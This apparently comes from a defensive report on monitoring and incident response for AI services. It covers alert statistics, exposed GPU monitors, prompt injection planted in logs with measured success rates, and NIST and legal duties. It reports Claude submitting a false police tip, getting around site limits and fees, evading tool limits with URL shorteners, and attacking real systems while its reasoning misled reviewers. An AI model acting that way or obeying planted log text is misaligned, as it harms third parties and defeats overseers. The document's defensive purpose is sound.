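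Independent monitoring sources matter when an attacker tampers with the monitoring data. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a research system that reconstructs attacks from incomplete records. In one simulation, an intruder silently dropped some records of programs starting, but a second logging tool still held the evidence. In another, forged network records reduced the system's precision by 8.7 percentage points, because extra evidence can also mislead. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes an automatic check that metrics, traces and logs agree, with the allowed disagreement set using clean data. It warns that correlated sensors can agree and still be wrong.

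The row for accounts assumes that 20,000 accounts send 50 requests each and that the 100 hostile requests come from four accounts. An ordinary account averages half a false alarm a day and has about a 0.015% chance of reaching five, the threshold for review, so roughly three innocent accounts reach it. The four hostile accounts sent 25 bad requests each and almost certainly reach it too. Staff then review about seven accounts, each with a history that makes it easier to judge.

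That result is too good to expect in practice, because false alarms cluster in particular accounts. If 200 of the accounts belong to people such as pharmacists, whose ordinary questions trigger the filter a fifth of the time, nearly all of those accounts will exceed the alert threshold every day, and staff will get about 200 alerts a day. Comparing each account with its own past removes most of these alerts, but it would also make a thief who takes over a pharmacist's account harder to detect.

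An attacker can also spread 100 requests over 100 accounts, which gives each account about one flag and triggers no alert. The operator can respond by grouping requests by other things the accounts share, such as a payment card, a network address or similar prompts. This is easy when attackers are careless. For example, grouping by address would have reduced most of GreyNoise's honeypot sessions to two items. An account alert comes only after the fifth flag, so grouping suits slow activity such as copying a model. The mail tool itself needs to block a single request that could send a contract to a stranger.

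The catch rate is much harder to measure in use than the false-alarm rate. Staff can estimate false alarms by checking a random sample of alerts. But the five missed attacks are among 989,906 requests that raised no alert, and a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of including one. The operator therefore has to measure the catch rate with planted attacks, as in the log drill, and repeat the test as attacks change. Canary credentials in the logs add an alarm that is almost never false.

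### GPU monitors open to the internet

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter is a widely used program that reads the temperature, load, memory use, power consumption and errors of a server's graphics processors. It publishes the readings on a web page, usually on port 9400, where a monitoring system such as Prometheus collects them.

Lava scanned the internet for these pages four times between March and May 2026. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that the company found more than 2,000 servers, listing a total of over 12,000 graphics processors worth an estimated $100 million. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations. All of them sent their readings unencrypted, and none required a login. Some ran on machines rented from specialist cloud companies, including Voltage Park, which confirmed that its customers had set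 up all 71 of the exporters on its network. Customers who rent a server can easily assume that the provider has handled encryption and logins.

The readings include the exact model and a unique identifier for each processor. An outsider can see which processors a company owns and when they are busy, and can follow one if it moves to another address. Nearly 60% of the processors in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when it looked, so an outsider could also pick out the machines with the most spare capacity. Lava later reported 32 NVIDIA B300 processors, whose export to China the US restricts, at addresses that appeared to be in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, Lava cautioned that a proxy or VPN could make hardware elsewhere appear to be there, and that the finding did not establish an export violation.

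A related program, Node Exporter, reports on the rest of the server. Lava found 12,096 public copies that described the fast network cards used to connect GPU servers. Some also gave the operating system and firmware versions, which lets an attacker target known flaws in those versions.

The more serious problem was that outsiders could crash the monitoring exporter. About a quarter of the exposed servers also published debugging pages meant for developers. Some of these pages keep a request open for as long as the caller asks, and each open request uses memory. Enough open requests could make the exporter run out of memory and crash, leaving the operator unable to see the processors' activity. Lava first blamed careless operators, but then reproduced the behaviour with NVIDIA's own unmodified container. Lava says the extra load might also slow down models on the same machine.

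NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and published it on 28 July 2026 as CVE-2026-47483. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists information disclosure as a possible effect, as well as the crash. Version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw, and the debugging pages are now off by default.

The same weakness was already known in other tools. Aqua Security's *300,000 Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks* had described these debugging pages in Prometheus and its exporters. AMD confirmed that its own exporter for graphics processors opened a port on every network interface by default, with no login. Part of the explanation is that the Prometheus security guidelines do not treat metrics as secret, according to Trend Micro's *Observability Exposed*. That assumption is sensible on a private network where only the monitoring server can reach the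 exporter, but much less so on a rented machine with a public address.

Exporters and the Prometheus server, which holds the readings of every machine, need private addresses and the same firewall rules as the model server. The operator should also cap each exporter's memory, so that a flood of requests may stop the exporter but won't use up memory the model server needs.

The monitoring system should also raise an alarm when readings stop. Prometheus records whether each collection succeeded, so a rule can alert staff after, say, three failures in a row. Prometheus can also send a message every minute to a separate service that calls someone when the messages stop, so that staff learn if Prometheus itself fails.

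Gateways need similar care because many of the monitoring signals come from them. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attacks on exposed LiteLLM gateways in which intruders collected credentials, set up ways to get back in and mined cryptocurrency. An intruder on the gateway can stop it from reporting their requests, so some alerts should come from comparing the gateway's log with the model server's.

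### Log entries written by attackers

The gateway writes some log fields, such as the time, status code and token count, but many others contain text chosen by whoever sent the request. These include the prompt, the names of uploaded files, the user name in a failed login, and the user agent (the name a browser or program gives for itself). *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that security tools should assume that attackers wrote some of the text the tools read. It also argues that decoys increase the danger, because an attacker who suspects one has a reason to plant text for whoever is watching. A hash chain doesn't help, because the attacker's text is in the entry from the start.

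An old form of the trick targets people who read logs. If a program writes its log as plain lines of text, an attacker can put a line break in a user name, followed by a false entry that seems to record something innocent. If the log viewer is a web page that doesn't clean the entries it displays, a script in the entry can run in the administrator's browser. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021) lists this failure to neutralise text among its logging weaknesses.

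AI assistants that read logs have made the problem worse, because they can follow instructions planted in the text. Tenable found such a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, and described it in *The Trifecta*. An outsider could send a request with instructions in the user agent field, and the assistant followed them when a customer later asked it to summarise the logs. According to Tenable's advisory, customers could see the planted text only if they opened the full details of the entry. Google has fixed the flaw. OpenClaw had a similar weakness, because it copied header text from incoming connections into its logs without cleaning it. Version 2026.2.13 cleans and shortens that text, according to PointGuard AI's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw Creates Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*.

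Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* that instructions planted in logs stay in storage and take effect when an analyst queries the model. A log kept for a year can therefore mislead the model a year after the attack. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a test in which planted text made agents hide attacks or report fictitious ones. Fictitious reports could draw staff away from the real target.

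In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often text planted in logs misleads a model that reads them. They generated artificial logs, added planted text to 120 malicious entries and gave them to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, for three tasks. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. Text that claimed to come from a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no special protection. The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict made it omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries. Hardly any of these summaries used the word "benign", so a check for that word would have missed nearly all of them.

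They then tried three defences. Putting each field in labelled tags, with a warning that the contents are untrusted, cut the 96% to 75%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases brought it down to 27%. Forcing the model to choose from prepared sentences, with the tags but without the filter, left it at 38%, presumably because the model had already accepted the false verdict when it chose. Averaged over all tasks and attacks, the success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with the prepared sentences. These results come from one older model and invented logs, so the percentages won't carry over to a current product. The ranking of the defences may not carry over either, because some differences are close to the margin of error of seven to nine points.

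Newer models differ widely in how often they follow commands planted in logs. Shah also let eight models act on cloud logs containing such commands. When told to fix problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. Even when told not to carry out fixes, Llama ran the command in 30% of trials. As with other prompt injection, the dependable defence is to give the assistant no way to act.

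The defences work best together:

- **Structured fields.** The logger writes each value into its own named field, as in the sample JSON record, so that an attacker's text can't pass for the time or the outcome.
- **Escaping.** The logger converts line breaks and control characters into harmless codes and cuts overlong values. The viewer shows entries as plain text and never loads links or images from them.
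- **Untrusted data.** The software labels every field that a sender can write and gives the model only the fields it needs. A summary of a night's traffic can usually be built from times, counts, status codes and tool names.
- **No powers for the reader.** The assistant can read logs and write a draft for a person. It can't run commands, contact outside addresses, change settings or close an alert.

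Escaping stops an attacker from forging a log line but not from putting a persuasive sentence inside a field, so the model should see as few of those fields as possible. There is some evidence that cleaning the fields works for agents too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted telemetry led agents that manage computer systems to compromise their own clusters. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal work.

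An assistant may still be useful for ranking alerts if it can only move them up the list. If a rule fires because the model file's hash has changed, a person should see that alert whatever the assistant's verdict. For less serious alerts, Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the assistant to cite the specific fields that support a harmless verdict, which gives the reviewer something to check.

### NIST controls and AISVS levels

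Two SP 800-53 controls, AU-06 (audit review) and SI-04 (system monitoring), cover most of this work. The AISVS levels below come from the March 2026 draft and may differ in version 1.0.

| Task | SP 800-53 | NIST baselines | Level in the AISVS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect known attack patterns | SI-04 | All | 1 |
| Alert on unusual token use per user and session | SI-04 | All | 2 |
| Detect odd conversations, excessive retries and systematic probing | SI-04 | All | 2 |
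| Notify the security team at once | SI-04(05) | Moderate, high | 2 |
| Escalate a sudden, unexplained change in behaviour | SI-04 | All | 3 |
| Look for hidden communication in model traffic | SI-04(18) | None | 3 |
| Review logs regularly and report findings | AU-06 | All | No direct match |
| Analyse logs together with monitoring data | AU-06(05) | High | No direct match |
| Protect logs and logging tools | AU-09 | All | 1, for logs |

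AU-06 lets the organisation decide how often to conduct reviews. A weekly review would satisfy it, but Elastic's attackers needed only eight minutes, so the alerts under SI-04 have to cover the time between reviews. According to FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, AU-06 also calls for closer review when the risk changes. The publication of a flaw in the company's own model server is one such change.

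NIST includes AU-06(05), which combines log review with vulnerability scans, performance data or system monitoring, only in its high baseline. Operators of smaller systems should adopt it anyway if they run their own graphics processors. A cryptocurrency miner on the model server creates no entries in the gateway's log, and the load it puts on the processors would look normal on a busy service. Operators can detect the theft only by comparing the log with the load and finding heavy processor use but few requests.

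## Responding to an incident with the logs one has

Operators often learn of an incident from outsiders rather than from their own monitors. Outside researchers alerted DeepSeek, Moltbook and the compromised hosting providers in the Dragos study to their problems. Staff then have to work out what happened from existing records, possibly while the service is still leaking data.

### What NIST and OWASP advise

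NIST's general advice is in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Revision 3 instead organizes the work under the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. According to CISO Insights' *Integrating Incident Response*, Govern, Identify and Protect serve as preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

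Revision 3 leaves out detailed procedures. Industrial Cyber's *NIST releases SP 800-61r3 draft on cybersecurity incident response recommendations* explains that these change often and differ too much between technologies and organisations for a fixed document to keep up. OWASP's guide to incident response for generative AI, first published in 2025, is more specific. It is for security teams that already handle ordinary incidents, and covers incidents particular to generative AI, such as prompt injection, poisoned data and leaks through a model's answers. A company still needs its own plan, with the names of its machines and of the people who may switch them off.

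### The sequence for a suspected compromise

Suppose a firewall alert shows that the sales assistant's model server tried to contact an outside address, although none are approved for it. The table lists the response steps in order and the records each step depends on.

| Step | Question | Log entry that answers it | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Is this an attack, and when did it start? | The blocked connection, and the requests that reached the server just before it | How far back to look |
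| Preserve | Are the logs complete? | Entry numbers and the last externally anchored fingerprint | Whether the intruder deleted entries |
| Cut network access | Has the traffic stopped? | Firewall entries for allowed and refused connections after the change | Whether the intruder has another way in |
| Revoke credentials | Which keys did the intruder use, and for what? | The cloud provider's and model suppliers' records of each key | What the thief did with the keys |
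| Check the model and configuration | What changed, and when? | Configuration changes with old and new hashes, and the model hash in each model call | Which answers came from an altered model |
| Restore | Which backup is older than the break-in? | The earliest hostile entry | Whether a backup contains the intruder's changes |
| Tell those affected | Whose data could the intruder reach? | User identifiers in model calls, and entries for access to the logs | Whom to leave out, so the company has to tell everyone |

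To confirm an attack, staff should compare the alert with a source that the suspect machine doesn't control, and set a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, after which they treat the alert as real. From the start, someone should record each action and its time in a place the intruder can't read. Staff email is a poor choice if the intruder may have a staff login.

Preserving evidence means copying the logs to separate storage and pausing automatic deletion. If a gateway holds conversations for only 24 hours, the team should copy those first. Memory is equally urgent, because a restart erases it, along with any malicious program that exists only there. The team should therefore turn off any feature that automatically replaces unhealthy machines. An ordinary cloud disk snapshot doesn't include memory, so the team needs a tool that does. The memory copy will contain prompts and keys, so it needs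 at least as much protection as the content log.

If data is still leaving a machine, staff should cut its network access before copying anything. They should leave the machine running and block its traffic with the cloud provider's firewall, since the intruder may control the machine's own firewall. On Amazon's cloud, removing a rule from a security group can leave existing connections open, so staff also have to block the traffic at the subnet level.

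The team should secure the network before replacing credentials, because an intruder who still has access can steal the new ones. It should then revoke every key on the machine, including keys the assistant never used, and end any sessions those keys opened. It should also look for new accounts like those the thieves in the Dragos study created.

Next, responders hash the model file from a copy of the disk, on a clean machine, and compare the result with a list stored elsewhere. A match doesn't prove that the file was never changed, since an intruder can swap a model and later restore the original. The hash logged with each model call helps to detect such a swap, unless the intruder could also make the server report a false one. The same check should cover system prompts, filter settings, tool lists and the retrieval database. The publisher's hash can replace a missing list for public weights,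 but a model that the company adapted itself has no reference unless someone saved its hash beforehand.

The team should rebuild the server from its version-controlled configuration with the flaw fixed, then repeat the release tests that nobody may waive. If the earliest hostile entry dates from 3 November and the company noticed on 24 November, the safe backup is the one from 2 November, but it lacks three weeks of genuine contracts. Staff have to reload those from the original source and check them.

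An operator can use metadata to identify the people affected, but not to determine what data was taken from them. After some attacks, even the list of people is uncertain. For example, no log records which conversations were in memory when someone exploited the Ollama flaw, so the operator would have to warn everyone who used the server while it was exposed.

### Shutting down or watching

Some investigators prefer to leave a compromised service running for a while because they may learn which other machines the intruder controls and which stolen keys work, whereas closing one route early alerts the intruder. This is a serious argument for waiting when a skilled intruder may have several ways in, but a weak one when the threat is a cryptocurrency miner or a botnet, whose next steps are already familiar.

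A model server is a bad place to watch an intruder, because every prompt passes through it in readable form and users are the ones harmed by any delay in removing the intruder. Watching is defensible only if the company has turned the server into a decoy, by moving its users to a clean copy, blocking outgoing traffic, and removing real data and working keys, and has put a named senior person in charge with a deadline. A company that can't arrange all this within an hour or so should shut the service down.

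If the logs are good, there is less to gain from watching an incident before shutting the system down, because investigators can reconstruct earlier activity afterward. If someone has manipulated the assistant but nobody has broken into the server, switching off the email tool and leaving the chat running may be enough.

### The Anthropic case

Anthropic's 2026 incidents involved its own models and no intruder, but its staff faced many of the same questions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around tokens or fees to reach data, and using URL shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. The company said the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

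At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a form with a tip to the Philadelphia police, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

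Anthropic's transcript contained the wording of the tip and showed that the name and contact fields were blank. It also contained the instructions, which barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Anthropic's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The transcript could not show what happened to the tip afterwards. The police learned from their own records that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). They were unaware of the tip until Anthropic called.

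Comparing transcripts also helps to choose a remedy. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A clearer instruction might have prevented the police tip, but the instruction to stop did not prevent these submissions. Blocking form submissions to outside sites would have prevented both incidents. An operator with only metadata logs would have seen two similar web requests and couldn't have told the cases apart.

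**Why detection was late.** Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the event. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had described a general gap in monitoring. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss a single event, but the paper predates the discovery, so its connection to this delay is an inference.

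The order of the search probably added to the delay. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), the review that Anthropic began in July focused on cybersecurity evaluations that were meant to have no internet access. Anthropic extended it only later to tests that use live websites, such as the one that produced the tip.

Even within cybersecurity, the first search was incomplete. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. It had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, including one with a fourth break-in, from January. The company then ran a scan that used little compute over 481 million transcripts, looking for signs of internet access, and had Claude read the 9.2 million (1.9%) that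 were flagged. This search found no other cases as severe. The tip came to light 19 days after the 9 September announcement.

The original search went wrong because it started from a belief about which tests were online. Network records are a better starting point, since a proxy's log lists the machines that connected, whether or not they were meant to. The log of tool calls can then show which connections were used to submit something.

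**Reliability of a model's explanation.** Anthropic also had to withdraw a conclusion it had based on a model's written reasoning. In July it said that Claude had apparently attacked real companies because it took them for part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning indicated that nothing real was at stake.

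Investigators should rely first on recorded actions and treat the model's explanation as weak evidence. Replaying a run requires the exact model version, the instructions and every tool result, so investigators can replay only conversations whose full content the operator kept.

Police told AFP that Anthropic had stopped the automated test that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The company also suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. An earlier cutoff had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted Claude's web tools. Its new blocking measures stopped every reported case when it tested them, but this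 is limited evidence if the company built the measures with those cases in mind.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection, but Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, which it did on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). ITmedia gives the date as 8 October and says the company was finishing technical checks. A short first message with the tip's date, page and text would have let the police find it at once, and Anthropic could have finished the checks afterwards.

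### Who must be told, and by when

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
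| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the data, to the data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of it, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation, to the people affected | Breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| California breach law | Business, to California residents | Theft of certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days after discovery |
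| California SB 53 | Developer of the most powerful models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident, as the law defines it | 15 days after discovery |

Article 73 of the AI Act is in a different chapter from the requirements that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should start to matter when those requirements do, on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the incident's causes. Preserving a full copy makes it much easier to restore service without destroying evidence.

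The 72-hour limit for notifying the authority already applies, and it keeps running while an organisation watches an intruder. The organisation can send an incomplete notice and add to it later. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the limit to 96 hours, so whoever maintains the plan should check which limit is in force. A supplier that processes data for a customer has to tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer then reports to the authority. Encryption can remove the duty to tell individuals if the thief can't read the data, which is another reason to store the content log's key separately from the log.

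Every US state has a data breach law, and these laws typically protect listed items, such as a name together with a social security or bank account number. A stolen chat log therefore triggers them only if users typed those items, and a company that stored no chat content may never be able to tell whether they did. Its lawyers would then have to decide whether the law applies based on the kind of information the assistant normally handles.

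The police tip appears to fall outside all the rules in the table. Nobody stole personal data, the test was not a high-risk use, and SB 53 is aimed at far more serious events. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give police a false report, but the law refers to "a person", as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out.

US officials responded on 9 October by saying that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The White House's Super Intelligence Force called the process "not optional". The statements quoted in the press give no deadline beyond "immediately" and cite no statute, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face for not reporting. Companies would still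 do better to report promptly, since the people affected may hold the only records of what the incident did.

### A one-hour exercise

SP 800-53 requires an incident response plan (IR-08) at every impact level, but requires testing it (IR-03) only at moderate and high. A small company can run a useful test in an hour. A week beforehand, without telling anyone else, the organiser adds a company-owned address to the mail tool's approved list and uses a test login to have the sales assistant email an invented contract to it. On the day, the team hears only that a stranger has reported receiving a contract, and it has to respond using the live logs.

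| Minutes | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Confirm | When did the email leave? Whose login sent it? Which document was attached? |
| 10–20 | Preserve | Do the assistant's log and the mail gateway's log agree? |
| 20–30 | Contain: revoke the test login and check that it no longer works | What else went to that address? What else did that login do? |
| 30–40 | Check | Who approved the address? Does the model file match its approved hash? Which model and prompt versions answered? |
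| 40–50 | Draft the first notice | Whose data was in the contract? |
| 50–60 | Score the answers and assign repairs | |

The organiser knows the true answers, so only correct ones count. If the team gets six of the ten right, it could answer 60% of the questions from the logs. For each wrong or missing answer, the organiser should note whether the system never recorded the fact, deleted the record too soon, or held a record that nobody present could open. Each problem needs a different fix, and the last may need only a change of permissions. The team should also try the exercise once when the usual log expert is away.

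The company should also record two times for both exercises and real incidents. Time to detect runs from the first harmful action until someone recognises it. If nobody noticed the planted email during the week, the company should record "more than seven days". Time to contain runs from recognition until a test shows that the activity can't continue. For the police tip, time to detect was 72 days. The nine days before Anthropic told the police count separately, as time to notify.

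Time to detect is measured only on incidents that someone has found, so it can rise when detection improves. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found incidents going back to April, a delay of about three months. In August it found the January incident among transcripts its first search had missed, which raised the longest known delay to about seven months. Rewarding staff for a low figure gives them a reason not to search old logs.
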